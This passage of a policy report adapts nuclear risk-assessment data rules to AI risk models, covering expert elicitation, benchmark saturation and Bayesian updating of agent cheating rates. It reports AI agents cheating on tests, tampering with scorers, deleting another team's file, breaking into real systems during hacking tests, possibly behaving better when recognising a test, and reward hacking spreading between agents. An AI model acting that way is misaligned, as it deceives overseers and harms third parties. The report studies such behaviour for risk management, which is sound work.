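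The NRC accepts that different analysts may make different assumptions and still comply with the standard. It gives the choice of data source as an example of an issue on which there may be no consensus. Reviewers must therefore judge whether the assumptions are appropriate, as well as check that the analyst followed the requirements. The owner must then list the key assumptions and the reviewers' opinion of them in its application, so that the NRC can concentrate on those assumptions.

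It isn't clear how well this works in practice. In one comment, staff said that the appendices where owners should summarise their assumptions did not seem to include any summaries from peer reviewers. In another, they gave the example of a plant that assumes its batteries will last six hours when their design life is four. A reviewer might write a finding about that. But if a second plant's report has no such finding, that plant may still have assumed six hours, and its reviewers may have missed the assumption or thought it was fine. The absence of a finding is therefore weak evidence that a particular number is sound.

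Reviews also vary from team to team. The draft lists greater consistency between reviews as a benefit NEI expects over time. A staff member replied that if the industry was still working towards this after almost 20 years of peer reviews, it might be "doing something fundamentally wrong". Another comment notes that nobody collects and reports the inconsistencies. NEI could presumably do so by comparing how different teams graded the same data requirements, although the full reports are generally proprietary.

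#### Reviewers from the industry

The reviewers' independence is also open to question. The draft's sample letter to an owner includes a request for the names of employees who can review other plants in return. Someone who writes a harsh report this year could therefore have their own plant reviewed by colleagues of the people they criticised. This gives reviewers an incentive to be lenient, though the draft and the comments contain no evidence that they act on it. But owners also learn from the methods of the plants they review, and the draft lists this exchange of experience as a benefit.

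Reviewers may lack expertise as well. According to a working-group paper published by the NRC, questions about reviewers' qualifications have occasionally come up after a review was complete. This causes trouble for both the NRC and the owner, who may already have relied on the results. One comment on the draft says that in the few cases where someone questioned a reviewer's qualifications, the reviewer's résumé was updated afterwards. Another says experts find it hard to admit they can't assess an unfamiliar method, and may talk among themselves until they are convinced they understand it.

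Even well-qualified reviewers can share a mistake with the analysts they review. EPRI's worked example of the consistency test used a spreadsheet function that dropped the fractional part of α. A reviewer who checked a plant's calculation against that example would have approved the same error. Repeating a few of the most important calculations by another method would be a better check.

Outsiders would have fewer conflicts of interest but would probably not find more errors, because reading a maintenance log and deciding whether a pump failed takes experience that is rare outside the industry. To limit insiders' conflicts, NEI's guide requires the final report to include reviewers' résumés and statements of independence, so that the NRC can see who did the work.

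#### What the NRC checks itself

The NRC can audit both the PRA itself and a team's report on closing findings. Owners must keep records that show why each requirement counts as met. NRC staff have also watched independent teams close findings, and they gave NEI feedback at a public meeting in July 2019.

The following month, NEI told the NRC that the latest draft of the guide did not include a few of the staff's comments as worded. The NRC endorsed the final version anyway. It evidently considered the process, combined with its own powers to audit, good enough to rely on. But peer reviewers still do most of the detailed checking.

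The choice of prior decides whether the pump request passes, so it belongs on the owner's list of key assumptions. If the owner doesn't realise this and the reviewers don't happen to sample that estimate, the NRC would probably catch an error only through an audit.

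## How AI risk models get their numbers today

Researchers have begun to build models of harm from AI that look much like a PRA, but most of the important numbers in them are experts' judgements. Few records support those judgements, so they are harder to check than a pump's failure rate, which an auditor can trace to the plant's maintenance records.

Researchers usually pick one way AI could contribute to harm, such as helping a criminal break into a company's network, and divide it into steps. They estimate the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, and multiply the probabilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a broader framework, in which assessors sample the possible hazards, trace chains of cause and effect forwards and backwards, and document their reasoning in a workbook.

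*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, led the project. The paper explains one of the nine in enough detail for a reader to check the arithmetic.

### A model of ransomware attacks

In this scenario, a skilled criminal group breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a vulnerable website or device. The group steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom. The model multiplies four factors:

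annual harm = criminal groups × attacks per group per year × probability that an attack succeeds × damage per successful attack

The number of attacks per year plays the same part as the frequency of an initiating event in a PRA. An attack succeeds only if every step does. These are the estimates for attackers who get little or no help from AI:

| Step | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
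|---|---|---|
| Find a target and obtain tools | 100% | 100% |
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Find the important systems and data | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Stay in contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Send the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
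| Encrypt the files | 80% | 60–90% |

The researchers took these values from industry reports, case studies and their own reasoning, and one expert reviewed the model. To estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds in running malicious code, for example, they considered that about half of companies have advanced detection software, that small firms often lack the staff to respond to its alerts, and that skilled attackers can disguise their code. They settled on 50 percent, though nobody had counted attempts and successes.

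Multiplying the most likely values for each step gives a 6.4 percent chance of success. With ten criminal groups, 200 attacks per group and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the expected harm is about $102 million a year. Setting every step to its 5th percentile would lower the chance of success to 0.1 percent, and setting every step to its 95th would raise it to 43 percent. The estimates are unlikely to all be that wrong in the same direction unless the researchers were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

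As in a PRA, the definitions have to match. Murray and colleagues estimate that 30 percent of victims pay the ransom, and they account for this in the damage by adding 30 percent of an average $550,000 payment, or $165,000, to $650,000 for recovery. They correctly leave the 30 percent out of the probability of success. Including it there as well would count it twice and remove most of the recovery costs, which victims bear whether or not they pay.

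The figure of 200 attacks a year is less consistent. The researchers estimated it in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400. They put the most weight on the lowest, which reflects how much work a ten-person group can do. The two higher figures assume that about 10 percent of attacks succeed. With the model's own success rate of 6.4 percent, they would be about 550 and 625, both above the 500 that the researchers chose as their 95th percentile. Readers can find this problem only because the researchers published their reasoning.

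### How benchmark scores enter the model

To estimate how much AI would help the attackers, Murray and colleagues used two *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks for testing AI models. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers chose five tasks from each and ranked them by difficulty.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. Each imagined an AI system that could solve a particular task but nothing harder, and estimated how well attackers would do with its help. For every estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed and revised their answers. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the full procedure.

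Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of five tasks on each of ten parameters. To limit the work, the researchers did not ask about steps whose baseline probability was already 85 percent or more.

A benchmark result then determines which estimates the model uses. When a new AI system solves a harder task, the analyst switches to the values the experts gave for that task. This is not a Bayesian update, because the values themselves stay the same. The researchers call their model a *Bayesian network*, which only means a set of quantities linked by conditional probabilities. They did not update any of the experts' estimates with a record of attacks.

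Some of the links between benchmarks and parameters are weak. Neither benchmark fits spreading through a network well, and the researchers doubt that the size of a ransom payment has much to do with either.

#### Simulated experts

Murray and colleagues produced their detailed ranges for attackers with AI by prompting an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five invented experts. The nine people did not supply these ranges. The next table compares some of them with the baseline. "AI of October 2025" means the best benchmark results at that time, and "saturated" means that AI can solve even the hardest of the chosen tasks.

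| Parameter | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% (25–90%) | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Spread to other machines | 65% (50–80%) | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |

The most likely values rise, but by much less than the width of the ranges. For annual harm with the AI of October 2025, the 5th percentile is $8.8 million and the 95th is $1.7 billion, about 200 times as much. The NRC's generic frequency for a large pipe break has an even wider range, so the width alone doesn't make the estimate useless. But Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

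The simulated probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' estimates on average, but simulated quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated one. The other eight scenarios have only simulated estimates, which the researchers suspect are too low.

The human answers had faults too. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

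#### What the experts disagreed about

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, published the individual answers from an earlier pilot. They asked experts for the probability that a criminal group could develop and deploy malware with AI's help, and told them that it was 25 percent without AI. Seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts worked in two groups. These are their final estimates for four of the five tasks:

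| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI system that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought puzzles are tidy and isolated, while real malware has to handle many connected problems at once.

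Each group settled on its own explanation during the discussion, so the experts' answers are not independent. Five people who agree within two groups provide closer to two pieces of evidence than five. Asking more experts might not settle the question, because they disagree about what a benchmark score means. The researchers recommend measuring the step more directly, with experiments that compare people's success with and without AI.

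#### When a benchmark runs out

In the model's setting for the AI of October 2025, the best system could solve 55 percent of Cybench tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) says that Anthropic has since reported pass rates near 100 percent for its model Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark "saturated".

The parameters that depend on Cybench should therefore already be at their highest setting. AI systems have kept improving, but the model has no higher estimate to switch to. To get one, someone would have to choose harder tasks and ask the experts again.

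### What evidence could update the numbers

AI developers and testers produce at least three kinds of evidence that might supply the counts of events and opportunities for a Bayesian update: evaluation runs, disclosed incidents and usage records.

#### Evaluation runs

Evaluation runs come closest to a nuclear plant's scheduled tests, because the tester controls the number of attempts. Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 AI models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. For the 506 runs under ordinary instructions, the published percentages correspond to 210 passes, 78 of which involved cheating, such as looking up the solution online. The study therefore provides counts of both events and opportunities.

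The audit also shows why the definition of an event matters. In it, 41.5 percent of attempts passed, but only 26.1 percent passed without cheating. An analyst who used the first figure to choose an expert's estimate could credit the AI with skills it had not shown. Earlier audits found much less cheating, including a rate of 0.3 percent in Cybench logs, so one benchmark's cheating rate may not apply to another.

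Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, covers more kinds of behaviour. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

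These headline results are percentages without counts. Faisal adds that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If every scenario had one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, but no whole number of runs out of 125 makes 62.8 percent, so there must have been more. The total is unclear, so an analyst can't tell how much weight to give the rates in an update.

#### Disclosed incidents

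Companies and researchers usually disclose an incident without saying how many similar occasions passed safely. Anthropic was an exception in July 2026, when it reported reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. The incidents spanned six runs, according to TechSpot, a technology news site.

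An analyst still has to decide what to count. Counting three incidents in 141,006 runs gives a rate of about 1 in 47,000, while counting six runs gives about 1 in 23,500. The choice of which runs to divide by matters more. An estimate of how often a model breaks into outside systems when a test is mistakenly connected to the internet should use only the runs with such a connection, which could be far fewer than 141,006. The incidents also involved different models, so a rate for any one of them would need that model's own runs.

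Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September. An analyst can't just add it to the other three, because the July total of runs covers only the first three. According to Anthropic's September alignment assessment, the models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards Anthropic builds into released versions. A rate from these tests may therefore be a poor guide to how the released versions behave.

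For real cyberattacks, the counts of attempts and successes are both incomplete. Murray and colleagues point out that criminals reveal very little, and mostly about attacks that worked. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can report only the attacks they notice. Data on how often each step fails are therefore rare. A hundred known successful ransomware attacks might have come from 500 attempts or 5,000, which would make the success rate 20% or 2%.

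#### Usage records

Developers can log what their models do in ordinary use. These logs could cover far more opportunities for failure than any test, and they would come from the conditions that matter most to a risk model.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how useful such evidence can be. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks and found new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. It paused access and built new tests from what it learned. But its summary doesn't give the number of failures or the number of tasks the model worked on, so an outsider can add these kinds of failure to a risk model but can't estimate their rate.

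The data on salt leaks at the University of New Mexico's test loop had the same limitation, but OpenAI presumably has enough usage data to calculate a rate, or could collect it.

### What the rules ask of risk estimates

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They may express the estimate as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".

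The code also requires a developer to revise its report to the regulator if something, such as a serious incident, materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, the developer must normally revise the report at least every six months. These requirements apply to the report as a whole, and the code does not specify when a developer must combine an expert's estimate with new data, or how much data would be enough.

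ISO/IEC 23894, the 2023 international guidance on AI risk management, recommends continual monitoring and review but gives no threshold for revising a particular number. Murray and colleagues expect that analysts will constantly have to update, retire and replace cyber risk models because attackers and defenders keep adapting. They do not set a date or an amount of evidence that would require a new estimate.

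### What outside assessors can see

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). They also worked under restrictions. When METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it could read the model's raw reasoning. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results.

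Developers have since begun to let assessors work inside their companies. In an October 2026 update on independent evaluators, Anthropic said it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It separately agreed to let METR investigate the incidents during hacking tests for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

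OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Two of the assessors have described their work:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that they may publicly explain the limits of their access.
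- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

Critics consider this access too narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned investigations.

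Even with full access, these assessments would not be equivalent to a nuclear peer review. The assessors mainly study how models behave and how well the company tests and monitors them. They could find evidence that an elicited probability is wrong, but no published arrangement specifies when the developer would have to change it.

The nearest equivalent to a peer review finding is in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In February 2026 Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was "very low". METR examined the argument, with access to some unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. The estimate was verbal, and there was no shared standard for how much evidence "very low" requires, so another reviewer could reasonably have applied a different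 test.

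## Data rules that AI risk models could adopt

A shared rule on evidence would have given METR a definite standard for testing Anthropic's "very low" risk assessment. Such a rule could draw on the nuclear rules, and AI researchers have already published some of what it would need.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) comes closest to the nuclear method. It suggests starting from the base rate of harm in a field, such as medical imaging or algorithmic trading, and refining it as incidents accumulate at a particular deployment. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes that the analyst set separate priors for an AI system's data, hardware and model before deployment, then continually revise them based on the system's observed behaviour. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes weighting experts' estimates by each expert's confidence and updating them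 with field data.

These proposals describe how to update an estimate. The nuclear rules also cover when an analyst must update it, what counts as evidence and who checks the work. The draft table below combines the two. Everything in its last column is an inference from nuclear practice, not a published proposal for AI.

| Draft rule | Published basis in AI research | Inference from the nuclear rules |
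|---|---|---|
| 1. Define each parameter so that two analysts would count the same events | *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains how finely to divide a scenario | The definition covers instructions, tools and safeguards as well as the AI model |
| 2. Match the standard of evidence to the decision | Murray and colleagues recommend their results for comparisons only | Two grades, and a test of whether a number could change the decision |
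| 3. Update every influential parameter that has a record | The three proposals above | The obligation to update, even when the record contains no events |
| 4. Check that the prior and the record agree | – | The whole rule |
| 5. Restart the record when the AI model or its safeguards change | *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that some test evidence soon becomes obsolete | The restart itself |
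| 6. Have independent people review the choices | *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* tested a reviewer with false estimates | Rules on independence, and false estimates as a routine part of review |

### Defining what to count

Testers disagree about what counts as cheating. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts an agent that tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts any action that goes outside the test's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibit. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6 percent of AISI's tests. Before combining that figure with Gray Swan's rates, an analyst has to check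 that both testers would count the same behaviour.

Even a single study can supply several rates. In Kouremetis's audit, 37.1 percent of passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. The cheating passes made up 15.4 percent of all runs, and a separate measure of the models' propensity to cheat was 33.0 percent. An analyst estimating the chance that an agent tries to cheat needs a different figure from one correcting a benchmark score.

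Strict instructions against cheating cut the AI models' propensity to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four of the 22 models cheated more under them. The parameter's boundary should therefore include the instructions, the agent's tools and any monitor that can stop the agent, just as a diesel generator's boundary includes its output breaker.

The definition should also state how the tester detects an event. AISI uses an AI monitor to read the records of each run, and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, says its cheating figures reflect what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any AI model. If a monitor caught 80 percent of attempts, a measured rate of 12.6 percent would mean a true rate of about 15.8 percent. Testers could estimate the detection rate by giving the monitor known cases of cheating,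 as AISI did.

It is harder to decide how finely to divide a scenario. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that experts may each imagine a different way of carrying out a small step, so that their combined estimates don't describe a coherent attack. It advises against splitting a step when there are data on its outcome but not on the mechanisms inside it. Nuclear analysts treat a motor-operated valve as one component for much the same reason.

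### Why the significance screen selects everything

Rule 3 applies only to influential parameters, so the analyst needs a way to find them. The nuclear screen uses Fussell-Vesely importance (FV), the share of total risk that comes from scenarios containing an event. This works for a reactor because most components appear in only a few of its many scenarios.

In the ransomware model, an attack fails if any step fails, so all the risk depends on every step. The term b in the earlier formula, R = a·p + b, is therefore zero, and FV is a·p divided by a·p, or 1, for every step. A step that nearly always succeeds gets the same score as one that experts can barely estimate, and the threshold of 0.005 excludes no steps.

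Adding more scenarios only partly solves this. When the total covers nine kinds of attack, each step's FV equals its scenario's share of that total. FV can then show that a whole scenario is minor, but it can't rank the steps within one.

FV does distinguish between steps when attackers have alternatives, and Murray and colleagues' method allows for alternatives. If one way into a network works half the time and another independently works 10 percent of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 55 percent of the time. The FV is 0.82 for the better way and 0.09 for the other, but even the lower figure is 18 times the nuclear threshold.

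#### Ranking by contribution to uncertainty

An alternative is to rank parameters by how much each contributes to the uncertainty in the result. Murray and colleagues calculate something similar for their four main factors (the number of attackers, attacks per attacker, the chance of success and the damage). Their measure, Borgonovo's delta, compares the spread of possible results before and after fixing one factor at a known value. All four factors contributed similar amounts. Using such a measure to decide which parameters need a record is this report's inference.

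For a chain of independent steps, there is a rough version that an analyst can do by hand. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, so the variances of the logarithms add up too. If each step's uncertainty is roughly lognormal, with a 5th percentile L and a 95th percentile U, its share of the total is

share = (ln(U/L))² / sum of (ln(U/L))² over all the steps.

Three steps from the ransomware model give:

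| Step | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile | FV | (ln(U/L))² | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% | 1 | 1.641 | 85.6% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% | 1 | 0.221 | 11.5% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% | 1 | 0.056 | 2.9% |

The most likely values give a 35 percent chance that all three steps succeed. By the same approximation, the 95th percentile of that chance is about 4.0 times the 5th. Learning the exact probability of getting into the network would cut that ratio to 1.7, but doing the same for gathering the data would cut it only to 3.9, so an experiment on that step would barely reduce the uncertainty.

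Three of the model's nine uncertain steps account for about 90 percent of the uncertainty in the chance of success: getting into the network, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights. That is few enough for a developer to study properly. The formula is only approximate, because a lognormal distribution allows values above 1, which are impossible for a probability.

A more serious weakness is that the ranking relies on the experts' own ranges. An overconfident expert gives too narrow a range, which makes the number look settled, much as a bad generic value can cause the nuclear screen to miss it. If the range for gathering data should have been 25–90 percent, that step's share would be 47 percent instead of 2.9 percent.

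The experts' ranges may be unreliable. Murray and colleagues tested whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as someone aware of the disagreement might. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. This is also a problem for the proposal to weight experts by their confidence, since the most confident expert may be the worst at judging uncertainty. A sensible precaution is to set a minimum width for any range based only on judgement, then rank the parameters again.

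Cut-offs that save experts' time need a similar check. Murray and colleagues left out steps with a baseline of at least 85 percent. The ransomware model has four uncertain steps of this kind, and raising all of them to 100 percent would increase the harm by 71 percent, even though AI could raise any one of them by at most 18 percent, which seems safe to ignore.

#### Which numbers could change the decision

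Rule 2 has two grades because ASME/ANS found that the nuclear standard did not need a third. The *comparison grade*, for ranking scenarios or choosing what to research, requires documented estimates with ranges, which Murray and colleagues already provide. The *decision grade*, for choices such as whether to release an AI model, requires a record to support any number that could change the choice. Without one, the developer must state openly that the choice depends on judgement.

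Suppose a developer has committed to strengthening its safeguards if the ransomware model's expected harm exceeds $150 million a year, a limit invented for this example. The baseline estimate is $102 million, so for a correction to one factor to bring the estimate to the limit, that factor's true value would have to be about 1.47 times the value used.

| Parameter | Estimate | Value that reaches the limit | Within the experts' range? |
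|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 294 | Yes (75–500) |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 74% | Yes (20–90%) |
| Get into the network | 60% | 88% | Yes (25–90%) |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 96% | No (50–80%) |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 103% | Impossible |

Gaining administrator rights contributes as much uncertainty as getting into the network, but most of that uncertainty is toward lower values, so it can't push the harm over the limit alone. The decision test is therefore a better guide than the ranking when there is a definite limit. The analyst still has to try combinations, as the NRC asks of plant owners. The harm would cross the limit if the estimates rose to 85 percent for gaining administrator rights and 80 percent for spreading.

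### Updating a cheating rate

A real update needs counts of events and of the opportunities for them to occur. Tests of AI agents can supply both counts, which the ransomware steps lack. The following calculation estimates how often a new AI model cheats on Gray Swan's tasks, using other models' rates as the generic data.

Press coverage of the tracker highlighted rates of 0.8, 4.1, 8.0, 50.9 and 62.8 percent for five models. Their mean m is 0.253, and their variance v is 0.0853. The beta distribution with the same mean and variance has

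weight = m(1 − m)/v − 1 = 1.22

α = m × weight = 0.31

β = (1 − m) × weight = 0.91.

This prior has the weight of only 1.2 runs, because the five models behave so differently that they provide very little information about a sixth. If the new model doesn't cheat in any of 50 runs, its estimated rate is 0.31/(1.22 + 50), or 0.6 percent. If it cheats in 5 of them, the estimate is 5.31/51.22, or about 10 percent.

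Here, 50 runs outweigh the prior by about 41 to 1, whereas in EPRI's aftercooler example the prior outweighed ten years of plant records by about 16 to 1. An AI developer therefore has much weaker grounds for relying on other models' cheating rates than a plant owner has for relying on generic data for a compressor part. The developer also has less excuse, since it can run 50 tests whenever it likes. For test behaviour like this, the case for requiring a system's own record is stronger in AI than in nuclear power.

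#### How far to trust the result

Gray Swan has tested 20 models, including these five, and publishes results for each, so a real update should use all 20. Twelve of the rates appear on the tracker's front page or in Faisal's report: the five above, a second 4.1, and 1.1, 14.1, 16.6, 18.6, 19.5 and 44.1 percent. These twelve rates give a prior with α = 0.56 and β = 2.17, which carries as much weight as 2.7 runs.

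| New model's record | Estimate from five rates | Estimate from twelve rates |
|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 25% | 20% |
| No cheating in 50 runs | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Cheating in 5 of 50 runs | 10.4% | 10.5% |

The larger list hardly changes the estimate for a model that has cheated, but it nearly doubles the estimate for one that hasn't. With no recorded events, the numerator is just α, so the choice of prior still matters even though the prior has so little weight.

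The calculation also treats each published rate as exact. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 4.1 percent, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. If that is a 95 percent interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. A full analysis would use such intervals to separate real differences between models from chance.

The runs may also not be independent, because Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and an agent that behaves well once in a scenario will probably do so again. If the new model's 50 runs were five repeats of ten scenarios, and repeats always had the same outcome, they would amount to only ten independent runs. If the model never cheated, the estimate would then be 2.7 percent instead of 0.6 percent.

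Agents that work together aren't independent either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Suppose one agent cheats 2 percent of the time, and when it does, its neighbour also cheats 44 percent of the time. The chance that both cheat is 0.9 percent, 22 times the 0.04 percent an analyst would get by treating them as independent.

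This resembles the common-cause failures that dominated the two-pump example, and risk models for teams of agents will need a parameter for it. Catching the cheat doesn't remove the problem, since in one of Vaid's experiments 34 percent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected.

The largest uncertainty may be whether agents behave the same way in ordinary use as in tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports no consensus on how to infer real-world effects from capability tests, particularly where several AI systems interact. The same doubt applies to tests of cheating. An analyst should therefore label the 0.6 percent as a rate in Gray Swan's tests and keep the rate in ordinary use as a separate parameter with its own record.

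### When the prior is too wide to check

The nuclear consistency check would flag very few results here. Under the five-rate prior, the new model would have to cheat in at least 45 of its 50 runs for the result to be surprising at the 5 percent level. Even a result with no cheating would not be surprising, because the prior gives a new model about a 26 percent chance of completing 50 runs without cheating.

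The check is more useful if the analyst groups similar models, as nuclear analysts group similar valves. Grouping by developer alone works poorly, since the rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Rates within its Gemini 4 family are more consistent. Three of them are 8.0, 18.6 and 19.5 percent, which give a prior equivalent to about 31 runs.

Suppose another Gemini 4 model doesn't cheat in 50 runs. Under the family prior, that record has a probability of only 0.8 percent, so the check flags a conflict. Google may have improved its training or safeguards, or the agent may have behaved better because it recognised the test. Combining the family prior and the new record anyway would give an estimate of 5.9 percent, about ten times the figure from the wider prior. Three models are not much to base a prior on, but the example shows why rule 4 should compare a new model with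 its closest relatives as well as with the whole market.

### When to restart the record

Under DA-D8, a plant that replaces a pump goes back to the generic estimate and restarts its own failure record. AI developers change their products far more often. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that evidence from red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, applies to one AI model and quickly becomes obsolete.

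Rule 5 would apply the same logic to any change that could plausibly alter the behaviour being counted, including new training, different safeguards and, given Kouremetis's results, new instructions. The continual updating that *CENTRY* proposes also needs such a rule, because a long clean record from an earlier version could otherwise hide a problem in the current one.

Suppose the old version of an agent cheated in 5 of 50 runs and the new version in none of 50. With the five-rate prior, the estimate depends on how much of the old record the analyst keeps:

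| Treatment of the old record | Estimate for the new version |
|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 5.2% |
| Count each old run as a tenth of a run | 1.4% |
| Restart | 0.6% |

A restart is the natural choice after major retraining, and partial credit may suit a small change. The one-tenth weight is arbitrary, so the analyst would have to justify it and show its effect.

Developers have a reason to favour restarts, since they usually change a system because it did badly. They could also train the system on the test, which would improve its score without necessarily improving its behaviour elsewhere. Gray Swan guards against this by keeping its test items private. Under rule 5, a developer should get the full benefit of a restart only if the new runs use scenarios the system hasn't trained on.

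### Reviewing the choices

Most of these rules require some judgement, so the developer needs reviewers who didn't build the risk model. As in a nuclear review, the reviewers should examine every rule and a sample of the numbers. For each sampled number, they should be able to read some of the underlying test records and reclassify them.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a way to test reviewers. Before sending twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert, the researchers falsified three of them and the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a reviewer who catches only 37 percent of errors would still catch all three about one time in 20. Repeating the test in every review would gradually show how much reviewers miss, and nuclear peer review could use such a measure too.

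Financial independence will be difficult to achieve. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The nuclear industry has a similar problem because some reviewers work for other plant owners. At a minimum, reviewers should disclose who pays them, and anyone who produced a test result shouldn't review its use in the risk model.

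### Objections to the transfer

#### AI has no stable population

Generic pump data are useful because pumps change slowly. An AI model may be obsolete within months, and its successor may behave quite differently, so a critic could say that there is no population from which to build a prior.

The Gray Swan example supports the critic on the facts, since its prior carried hardly more weight than one run. But a weak prior is a reason to collect the system's own data, and Bayes' theorem can handle a weak prior without special treatment. The NRC also has data rules for reactors with no operating history. Its guidance in ISG-028 lets applicants use generic data for an unbuilt plant if they document their assumptions, so that later analysts can replace them with evidence.

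The comparison is limited because nobody can calculate an AI model's failure rate from the known rates of its parts, as analysts can for an unbuilt light-water reactor that will contain familiar pumps and valves. Molten salt reactors are a closer parallel, and the NRC's data rules for them are still in trial use.

Judging which past incidents are relevant to a new product may help. *RiskLens* (2026) studies when a failure in one setting is useful evidence about another, and presents a tool that ranks documented incidents for a proposed AI product. The ranking could help an analyst choose scenarios, but it doesn't supply a failure rate.

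#### Attackers adapt

Unlike a pump, an attacker looks for the weakest part of the plant. The ASME/ANS standard excludes sabotage and terrorism, so it offers no precedent for handling deliberate attacks.

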